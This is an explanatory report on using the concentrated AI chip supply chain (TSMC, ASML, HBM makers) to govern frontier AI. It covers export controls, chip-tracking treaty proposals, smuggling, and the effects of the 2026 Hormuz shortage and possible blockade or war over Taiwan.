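# Chip concentration as leverage for governing frontier AI

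## How AI chips are made and why a narrow supply chain matters

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, measured in operations or in chips. Compute governance means using access to compute, or information about it, to influence how people develop and use AI. It attracts interest mainly because frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, needs very large numbers of AI chips. These are high-end data-centre processors designed for AI work, such as Nvidia's Blackwell or Google's TPU. TSMC, a company in Taiwan, makes almost all of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. TSMC is the largest foundry, a company that manufactures chips other firms design. A government that can direct TSMC, or one of the few suppliers TSMC cannot do without, gains some say over who builds frontier AI.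 Because production is so concentrated, one earthquake or blockade could also stop it for nearly everybody.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for using chip concentration to govern AI in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Their first premise is that compute largely determines what a frontier system can do. Developers doubled the compute behind notable AI systems roughly every six months, a 350-million-fold rise over thirteen years. Graphics processor performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, or about 40- to 90-fold over the same period. Most of the remaining growth came from buying more chips and running them together. Serving a finished model to large numbers of users also takes thousands of chips. Sastry and colleagues concede that small specialised systems can be dangerous on little compute, and they leave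 those to other kinds of regulation.

A rule about AI chips can apply to the stock of chips already in use or to the flow of new chips made each year. By the start of 2026, the stock had passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip commonly used as a unit of comparison, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of the computing power in place at the end of the year had been added that year. The flow, measured by the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

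This growth matters for any control that applies only to new chips. If the number of chips made each year grows steadily by a factor g and old chips stay in service, then after t years the chips made since the control began account for 1 − 1/gᵗ of the stock. If g is 2.5, that share is 60% after one year and 84% after two. If growth were 25% a year instead, the share after two years would be 36%. So while the boom lasts, a control on new chips comes to cover most of the stock fairly quickly, though it never covers the chips buyers owned before it began.

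### From design to data centre

An AI chip begins as a set of design files. The best-known designers, Nvidia and AMD, are American companies that employ tens of thousands of people and take a year or longer to produce a cutting-edge design, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. *Artificial Intelligence*, by the economist Akimitsu (2026), puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 86% on 2025 figures, and the combined share of the three largest sellers of chip-design software at 74% of their market.

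The files go to a foundry, which builds the circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers. The finest layers require EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a node, and current AI chips use the nodes that the industry labels 3 to 5 nanometres. Epoch AI estimates that the foundry TSMC accounts for about 90% of production at the advanced nodes.

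Two other figures are often used in place of that 90%, but they measure different things. TSMC's share of the whole foundry business reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to data from the market researcher TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was next with 5.9%, followed by China's SMIC with 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). This market includes older and simpler chips, so the 72.5% understates TSMC's share of the kind that frontier AI needs. The second figure is Taiwan's reported 92% share of the world's production of leading-edge logic chips, meaning processors as opposed to memory. Akimitsu repeats this figure, but it comes from a 2021 source and covers Taiwan, whereas Epoch AI's figure covers TSMC. TSMC has since started production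 in Arizona, so Taiwan's share can no longer be treated as TSMC's.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and keep it supplied with data. Three firms make it: SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. According to estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026), SK hynix took 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total is 101%, presumably because of rounding). Samsung may have overtaken SK hynix since then. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported that the investment bank Bernstein, working from Korean export statistics, put third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix.

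Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one chip. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot make the connections dense enough, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC holds about 90% of this step too, according to the 2025 figures Akimitsu uses, so most AI chips pass through the same company twice. In Epoch AI's model, the foundry makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before.

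The chips then go into data centres. Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Many AI developers rent from firms like these instead of owning chips. Epoch AI also reports that 72% of the AI compute that has come onto the market since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

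### Putting the steps on one scale

These shares are hard to compare because one is a single firm's share of a market and the next is the combined share of three firms. Akimitsu converts them to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A lone supplier scores 100² = 10,000. TSMC's 90% of advanced packaging contributes 90² = 8,100, and the remaining 10% can add at most 10² = 100. Squaring makes the index respond strongly to one dominant firm; ten equal firms would score only 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

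| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

United States agencies treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu's main finding is that the index is lowest for AI models and cloud services, where competition authorities look hardest, and rises as one moves back towards the machines and materials. The figures for models and cloud are less reliable than the one for EUV, which has only one seller and so leaves little to estimate. The model figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models,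 and Akimitsu calls it a snapshot of one platform. It leaves out everyone who goes straight to a big company's own app, so it may well make the market look less concentrated than it is. The cloud figure covers revenue from all kinds of cloud work, so it is only a proxy for who holds the compute. HBM lies between the two ends of the table, and its figure changes over time, with the newer revenue shares from the second quarter of 2026 giving about 3,900.

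Market share also doesn't show whether buyers could manage with something else. Akimitsu argues that each layer is a single step in building an AI system, with few or no ready substitutes. That seems right for most layers, but EUV is less certain because Sastry and colleagues mention an argument that other methods could print high-end chips, though considerably less efficiently. A step is a chokepoint only if it has no ready substitute and whoever controls it can deny the product to others.

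A supplier can threaten its customers by withholding an input or by raising its price, and Akimitsu separates these threats with a standard result from the theory of costs. If an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by θ per cent. Gallium, a metal that China refines almost alone, is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a steep price rise would barely affect the total, but a chip that needs gallium can't be made without it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), by contrast, had grown to about two-thirds of what designers spend on an AI chip's components by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a 10% rise in its price adds 6 or 7% to the cost of components. A firm with a strong position in HBM can therefore hurt its customers through price alone. For governments that want to decide who gets AI chips at all, the ability to withhold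 them matters more than the ability to raise prices.

### Why new supply comes slowly

Sastry and colleagues describe the AI chip supply chain as inelastic, meaning that output responds little to a rise in price. They point to EUV machines, which took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. DRAM, the type of memory that HBM stacks, is a more recent example. In the third quarter of 2026, worldwide DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year before, while shipments counted in bits rose only about 4%, according to Counterpoint Research estimates reported by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 in *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Counterpoint expects the main new factories to start production only in 2028. With all three HBM makers effectively sold out, some customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and the EUV machines to go in them, as Epoch AI recounts.

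Some steps are more flexible. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, processors, HBM and CoWoS packaging have all been scarce since 2023, but TSMC raised its packaging capacity from roughly 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. Packaging was the tightest step in late 2024 and early 2025, and then memory became the tightest. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about 11% of the leading-edge logic supply in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding phone and PC makers instead of waiting for a new factory. Epoch AI expects this to get harder as Nvidia's Rubin and other new chips move to the 3-nanometre node.

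"Inelastic" is a slightly misleading word for an industry whose output of AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but the list of suppliers hardly changes. Nearly all the growth has come from existing suppliers. A newcomer at the leading edge would need years of manufacturing experience, and very probably machines from ASML, before it could sell anything comparable. Fast growth in output is manageable for a regulator who wants to work through the existing suppliers, but the rapid entry of new ones would be a problem.

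### What makes compute governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute governance is feasible because of four properties of compute, one of which is that it is detectable at large scale. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the size of one that Amazon Web Services had announced, draws more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling, and needs a large building that satellites can usually detect. An operator might still hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and observers can't tell what a data centre is running just by seeing it.

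Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, and two users cannot have the same computing time at once. Published data and algorithms are hard to restrict because they are easy to copy, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. The United States government ran into this problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is also quantifiable, since chips can be counted and each has a measurable speed, memory and bandwidth. Researchers' skill has no such unit, and citation counts are a poor substitute. The fourth property is the concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues rate compute against the other inputs to AI and against the resulting trained model.

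| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements from early 2024, and individual ones could be disputed. The last column shows why concentrated supply is not enough for governance. Few organisations can produce a frontier model, but the model itself is a file that is hard to detect and easy to copy. If its maker publishes it or someone steals it, the small number of producers no longer matters.

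Sastry and colleagues state that the concentrated supply chain strengthens the other three properties of AI chips, which are that they can be detected, counted and withheld from particular users. Pick-up trucks also have those three properties, since a truck is visible, its owner can lock it, and anyone can count trucks in a car park. But firms in many countries make trucks, so a state that wanted to keep them from a particular buyer, or to know how many that buyer had, would need the cooperation of dozens of manufacturers and their governments. With AI chips, a regulator could get a world total from the production records of very few companies instead of surveying every data centre, and could use the same companies' sales records to decide where to look for large clusters. Concentration has the largest effect on the ability to withhold chips. Anyone who holds a chip can cut off a user, but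 that user may go elsewhere unless there is no other seller.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) apply the same reasoning to how states might enforce an international agreement on AI. They consider it feasible to track new chips because only a handful of factories, packaging plants, HBM producers and EUV suppliers exist. In the worst case, they add, the parties could halt production altogether. They treat existing chips as a separate problem for inspectors and satellites. Concentration therefore helps a regulator control the flow of new chips, but for the existing stock the regulator has to rely mostly on the other three properties. Concentration is also the least secure of the four properties. Chips will still be physical objects that draw power, but the number of firms able to make them could change, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge.

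### Firm, place and jurisdiction

"Concentrated" can mean that few firms perform a step, that the work happens in few places, or that few legal authorities can give the firms orders. Discussions of chips often conflate these meanings, though the same product can be much more concentrated in one sense than in another. HBM's concentration index is about 3,900 by firm, based on shares for the second quarter of 2026. The index rises to about 7,200 when those shares are grouped by the makers' home countries, because South Korea has 83%. Akimitsu finds a much wider gap among frontier model developers, with an index near 500 by firm and above 5,000 by country, because almost all of them are American or Chinese.

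A natural disaster or blockade can interrupt production at any plant in the affected area, and a firm's home country is only a rough guide to where its plants are, since firms also run plants abroad. A country's jurisdiction, meaning its power to make firms obey its laws, can extend well beyond its borders. In December 2024 Samsung, a Korean firm, shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers before new American export controls effectively closed that market, according to Epoch AI. China has leverage further up the supply chain, since it produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium and has required licences for exporting the metal since 2023.

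Chip production at TSMC used to be concentrated in one company, one place and one legal jurisdiction, and the three overlapped closely enough that a single figure could describe them all. Each wafer that TSMC makes in Arizona instead of Taiwan lowers the island's share of production and brings a little more production directly under American law, but leaves TSMC's market share unchanged. A blockade of Taiwan would then stop somewhat less of the world's supply, while a regulator who relies on TSMC's records would notice no difference.

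## How governments use the narrow supply chain and where control fails

Sastry and colleagues describe three capacities that governments could gain through compute. Visibility is the ability to track who is developing and using advanced AI. Allocation is influence over which AI systems get built, when and by whom. Enforcement is the ability to make developers comply with rules. They list four possible mechanisms for each without recommending any, and they disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

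An international registry of AI chips would help governments see who has them. Because so few companies make the chips, officials could check buyers' declarations against the producers' records, and a buyer could not hide chips simply by leaving them out.

Governments could allocate chips by deciding who may buy them, which would redistribute AI development between countries. This works only while a refused buyer has no other seller.

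One enforcement mechanism is a compute cap built into the hardware. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so a chip that could connect at full speed to only a limited number of others would still suit ordinary users but would be a poor choice for a very large training run. Only a few designers would have to build in the limit. Governments can already count chips and withhold them, but controls inside the chip are mostly still proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, which is about as long as Ansari expects chipmaking to stay sufficiently concentrated.

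### Following a chip from the factory

Proposals for an international AI treaty rely heavily on counting operations and chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The prohibition is strict enough to rule out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent (roughly $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

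Koopmanschap and Barten describe how inspectors would make sure that new chips end up in monitored data centres. Inspectors would start at the foundry's factory, or fab, and count the processors it produces. They would then follow the processors through testing and packaging, and confirm that an operator had installed the finished chips in a monitored data centre. Because of the lag between fab and shipment, inspectors would know nearly four months ahead roughly how many chips to expect. If fewer arrived and testing failures did not explain the shortfall, some had gone missing. By default, the parties would refuse any transfer of chips or chipmaking equipment outside the system, and they would halt production at any fab that inspectors could not track.

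According to the treaty proposals, fewer than 20 fabs would need monitoring. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this supply chain with the one for nuclear technology. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries with certified regulation of frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. It would start with a unique identity number for every chip, and later add chain-of-custody records and random audits. The small number of sellers is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out the companies that buy AI chips by the million for ordinary commercial use. Each of those chips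 needs tracking after the sale.

If a treaty began today, governments would know far more about chips made next year than about those that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten report, from Epoch AI's data, that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. They attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Public data on the chips' locations is sparser. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounted for only 15% of them, although a government with access to permits, informants and intelligence could do better. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, which is more than 600 times the limit of 16 that Scher and colleagues would impose.

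### How American law reaches Taiwan and the Netherlands

No government has tried production tracking on this scale, but the United States has tried withholding chips. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. The bureau widened the controls in October 2023 and added high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment in December 2024.

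Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so controls covering only goods shipped from the United States would achieve little. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods if the manufacturer relied on listed American technology or software, or on equipment derived from them. The rule covers TSMC's advanced chips because leading designers use American design software and leading fabs use American tools. TSMC therefore needs an American licence to send a listed AI chip to China, even if the chip has never been in the United States. If TSMC refused to comply, it would risk penalties and the loss of tools that it cannot easily replace.

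The controls also make foundries do some of the checking. Foundries and the companies that package and test chips must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer has approved status or there is specific evidence to the contrary. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrowed the ways of overcoming that presumption, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster. This requirement is practical only because so few companies can make or package such chips.

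US control over ASML depends more on Dutch cooperation. ASML's machines contain American components, which gives the United States some legal claim over them, but the company exports from the Netherlands and needs Dutch licences. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China. The United States can press the Dutch to maintain this policy, but it can't grant or refuse the licences itself.

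### What China may buy

The United States has loosened chip controls as well as tightened them. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on the H200, a Nvidia chip from the generation before Blackwell, and on comparable or slower chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that licences would be refused with case-by-case review of exports from the United States to buyers in China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and stay within a cap on memory bandwidth. TPP is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles.

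The seller must have the chips tested by an independent American laboratory in the United States before export, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The seller must also certify that the order will not divert foundry capacity anywhere in the world from similar or better chips for American users. This last condition makes sense only if Chinese and American orders compete for the same few production lines. It is an allocation policy in Sastry and colleagues' sense, and it gives American customers priority.

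By late November 2026 the licensing position was as follows.

| Proposed sale | American licensing position |
|---|---|
| H200-class or slower chips, shipped from the United States to China or Macau | Case by case, if the seller meets the conditions |
| Faster AI chips to China or Macau | Presumption of denial |
| Controlled AI chips sent to China from a third country | Presumption of denial |
| Controlled AI chips for a Chinese-headquartered company elsewhere in the world | Presumption of denial |
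| Chips for a data centre anywhere that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP | Licence required |
| Chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Licence required, with an exclusion for qualifying American-headquartered buyers |

The restriction on Chinese companies abroad dates from November 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated it in May. The data-centre and five-country requirements came with the November 2026 rule. They respond to companies renting chips that they are banned from buying. Chinese companies had been training their models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 570 chips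 at the H200-class limit, so it covers clusters far smaller than those used for frontier models. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

The United States licenses sales of H200s to China, but few have been exported so far. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals, so American reluctance doesn't seem to be the main reason. China also had its own approval process. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported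 in August that the first chips had reached ByteDance and Tencent. The American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. The United States can use its position in the supply chain to block sales, but it can't make China accept them, and Beijing has reasons to favour chips from its own manufacturers.

### Leakage and the gap in Taiwanese law

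Ansari points out that export controls depend on abilities they do not provide. Officials need to verify who is using a chip after its sale, detect shipments that pass through third countries, and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power. A foundry's records can show that it made a chip and which customer took delivery, but not who the third or fourth owner is.

The resulting leakage is substantial, but nobody knows its precise size. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Individual prosecutions involve far fewer. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including employees of Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro, over 74 servers with Nvidia B300 chips that had gone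 to China through Japan and Indonesia. At the usual eight chips per server, these would have held about 590 chips. Customs officers stopped another 56 servers (Stan 2026, *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*).

The prosecutors accused the nine of using false paperwork, perhaps because of a gap in Taiwan's own law. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but in June 2026 it did not treat exporting them to China without authorisation as a crime, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). American law prohibited the same sales without a licence, so American officials could penalise the companies involved, while Taiwanese prosecutors had to find some other offence.

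Taiwan has moved slowly to close the gap. In February 2026 it signed a trade agreement with the United States that included commitments on export controls. By October the government planned to add AI servers and the latest chips to its list of controlled goods, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a fine of about $92,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. In November, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reported that the economy ministry intended to align local rules with the American foreign direct product rule. Stan reports that in early December the ministry was still studying the wider controls and discussing them with companies.

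Stricter export rules risk a rebuke from Beijing, and some in Taiwan would prefer not to copy American policy wholesale. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) quotes a local researcher who wants the government to examine older American blacklist entries for gaps instead of automatically adopting every one. Business risks, however, give Taiwan a reason to tighten its rules. In early December Nvidia disclosed that it was re-evaluating some shipments in Taiwan for compliance with American rules and that its board was investigating possible breaches. Taiwan's main stock index fell 5.1% on the next trading day.

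Taiwan, where the factories are, had weaker rules on resale than the United States. American law had filled much of the gap, but the United States relied on Taiwanese customs officers and courts to enforce it locally, just as it relies on Dutch licensing officials to regulate ASML. A small number of governments can control advanced chips if they agree, but any one of them can let chips or machines through.

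### If training needs less compute

Even perfect control of chips would lose its value if dangerous AI no longer needed many of them. Barnett (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Matching the performance of a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would, in two years, take about 10²⁵ operations at the low rate and about 3 × 10²² at the high rate.

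Sastry and colleagues reply that frontier models keep needing more compute. Developers use better algorithms to build stronger models with the largest clusters they can afford, and rarely just to build last year's model more cheaply. If training compute kept doubling every six months, a frontier model in two years would take 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, over 140 times as many as it would then take to train today's model at the low rate. Anyone building the most capable system would still have to buy many chips.

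This works well as a defence of rules about the newest models, but it is less persuasive for a fixed danger, such as a model good enough to help someone make a biological weapon. That level of ability stays just as dangerous when better models appear, and reaching it takes less compute over time. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would drop below the treaty limit of 10²⁴ in a little over four years at the low rate and in about 14 months at the high one. Compute governance could give people time to prepare for a dangerous capability, but it couldn't keep that capability out of reach permanently.

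Scher and colleagues recognise the problem and would also restrict research into better algorithms. That might work, but algorithms are much harder to detect or withhold than chips, so their treaty would rely partly on the kind of control that compute governance was supposed to make unnecessary. Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to keep working as compute requirements fall, since inspectors follow every chip regardless of the size of the cluster it joins. They think the search for hidden data centres would fail first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

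### Who holds the power

A system that lets a few governments and companies decide who may build advanced AI also gives them a great deal of power over everyone else. Sastry and colleagues count this among the main risks of compute governance, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. They propose five safeguards. Governments should leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, develop monitoring methods that protect privacy, and use compute controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting before harm occurs. They should also regularly review which technologies the controls cover, and set substantive limits and fair procedures for every control.

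American practice satisfies some of these safeguards better than others. The Bureau of Industry and Security has revised its controls repeatedly, and the data-centre rule has a threshold that spares small customers, but the bureau's procedures are weaker. The January 2026 rule took effect on the day of publication, and the law behind it allows the bureau to make such changes without prior notice or public comment. The November rule also took effect on publication, with comments open until January 2027. By then, companies in Malaysia or Brazil will have needed licences for two months, while qualifying American-headquartered buyers in the same countries remain exempt. The safeguards are advice to the governments that impose controls, and the countries subject to those controls have no obvious way to insist on them.

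An international agreement would spread the power more widely, though perhaps not by much. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the system. They admit that this creates some openings for authoritarian abuse, but consider the danger smaller than on the present course. The council could later admit other states with particular leverage over AI, a description that would fit South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Taiwan's admission would presumably need China's consent, which is hard to imagine.

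## What a blockade or war over Taiwan would do to control of AI chips

The controls described so far depend on factories in Taiwan continuing to run and their operators continuing to obey American law. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. A crisis could stop the factories or leave them running under Chinese orders, and these outcomes would pose very different problems for anyone trying to govern AI through chips.

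| Case | New chips | Chips already in use | Who can grant or refuse supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy or materials shortage | Dearer to make, but little changed unless fabs run out of an input | Little changed | The United States and its partners, as now |
| Quarantine or blockade, fabs intact | Anywhere from near normal to none | Worth more as deliveries slow | Washington by licence, Beijing by letting cargo pass |
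| War that destroys the fabs | Only what plants elsewhere can make, for years | Nearly all the compute available | Data-centre owners, surviving chipmakers and suppliers of equipment for new fabs |
| Chinese capture of working fabs | Continue if foreign suppliers keep serving the fabs | Still mostly in the United States | Beijing for new chips, the present owners for old ones |

### The Hormuz shortage of 2026

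Taiwan has already faced a shortage of energy and materials. At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and most shipping stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The closure cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). Taiwan gets roughly 30 to 40% of its electricity from gas, which has to arrive by ship.

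Fabs can't run without electricity, but like gallium it is a small part of their costs. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's consumption. At the average industrial price that would have cost around $3 billion, less than 3% of the company's revenue. Epoch AI therefore expected the fabs to keep running unless power prices rose well over tenfold. A tenfold rise would have taken about 30% of revenue, and TSMC's operating margin was above 50%.

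Helium looked more worrying. Chipmakers use it to cool wafers and as an inert gas, and about a third of the world's supply comes from the Persian Gulf. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Taiwan's chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. Qatar's supply was cut off soon afterward. Epoch AI thought AI chipmakers would probably outbid other helium users, though it was less confident about this than about electricity.

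The disruption outlasted an April ceasefire. In June, Taiwan's state energy company, CPC, hoped to receive Qatari LNG from early September (Liu 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). In July, the conflict spread to the Red Sea and the economy ministry brought forward its winter fuel planning, although domestic supply remained stable (Chuang 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*). The ministry also rejected a warning from Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, that an interruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy (Focus Taiwan 2026, *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning*).

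Ship-tracking data showed no Qatar-linked LNG tankers passing through Hormuz in August, though some may have crossed with their transponders off, according to Asian Oil and Gas' *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026). Traffic then recovered, and 31 loaded LNG tankers left through the strait in October, the most in any month since the war began, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Hormuz LNG Traffic Hits Highest in October since Iran War Began* (2026).

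TSMC's third-quarter revenue rose 16.2% from the previous quarter to $46.7 billion (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). Its net profit rose 68.7% from a year earlier, setting a record for the sixth quarter in a row (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). Higher prices, rather than more chips, may explain some of the revenue growth, but these results make it unlikely that TSMC's fabs were idle.

The Taiwanese state absorbed part of the cost. In September the economy ministry postponed a decision on electricity prices, kept existing rates through December and sought NT$71.1 billion (about $2.24 billion) in government funding (Liu 2026, *Taiwan delays 2026 power rate decision as war drives fuel costs higher*). The government also proposed an extra budget of NT$607.6 billion, nearly 70% of it for energy subsidies and investment (Eco-Business, *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*).

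The Epoch AI forecast held up, but Hormuz is weak evidence about a blockade of Taiwan because Taiwan's ports stayed open in 2026, and its government said a "major" LNG producer had promised to meet its needs. In a blockade, tankers might be unable to reach the island even if TSMC were willing to pay a hundred times the usual price for gas.

### A quarantine that lets chips through

Eyck Freymann of Stanford's Hoover Institution told Fox News (2026) that China could isolate Taiwan without firing a shot. Even without a declared blockade, military drills, ship inspections and restricted zones might make the route risky enough for insurers and shipping companies to withdraw voluntarily. Unlike oil, advanced chips have no strategic reserve to cover the lost supply.

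*Annexation of Taiwan* (Collins and Erickson, 2024) describes a more selective, "porous" blockade. Chinese ships would stop weapons but let through food, energy, chipmaking supplies and finished chips. TSMC's foreign customers would have a reason to urge their governments to accept the blockade, because resisting it could cut off their chip supply.

A porous blockade of Taiwan could leave the flow of chips almost unchanged while giving China some control over it, including the power to delay deliveries to American buyers. The United States could still forbid sales to Chinese buyers. Inspectors might continue to count processors at the fab, if China let them travel there.

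Such an arrangement would probably not be stable. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran 26 war games in which Chinese forces boarded ships bound for Taiwan. According to Fox News, the think tank concluded that China could do serious economic harm but that the confrontation could quickly grow into a war with the United States. American intelligence agencies reported in 2026 that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade and no fixed timetable for unification. Gradual pressure therefore looks more likely than a landing, though judging by the war games, such pressure could lead to a landing.

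### Destroyed fabs and captured fabs

If a war destroyed the fabs, building new production lines elsewhere would take at least two to three years even in an emergency programme, and five years may be more realistic, according to Collins and Erickson. The builders would have to replace a skilled workforce and a network of chemical and gas suppliers as well as the buildings. Collins and Erickson cite an estimate from the consultancy Deloitte that the 2021 chip shortage cost companies more than $500 billion in lost revenue, even though chip output was still growing, only more slowly than demand.

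If a blockade or war cut off Taiwan's chip production, the United States would have much less to withhold through export controls. The three makers of high-bandwidth memory would still have memory to sell, but there would be few processors to use it with. ASML would gain influence because every country trying to rebuild production would want its EUV machines, and its delivery order would help determine who made AI chips next. The Dutch government, which licenses those exports, would also gain influence.

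Collins and Erickson imagine China capturing TSMC by quarantining Taiwan, then lifting the quarantine in return for a controlling stake in the company. The island would remain nominally sovereign. They compare this to Nazi Germany's takeover of the Škoda arms works in Czechoslovakia just before the Second World War. Beijing could reserve the best chips for Chinese companies, or sell to foreigners only if they handed over intellectual property or accepted its control of Taiwan. They think American export controls would collapse.

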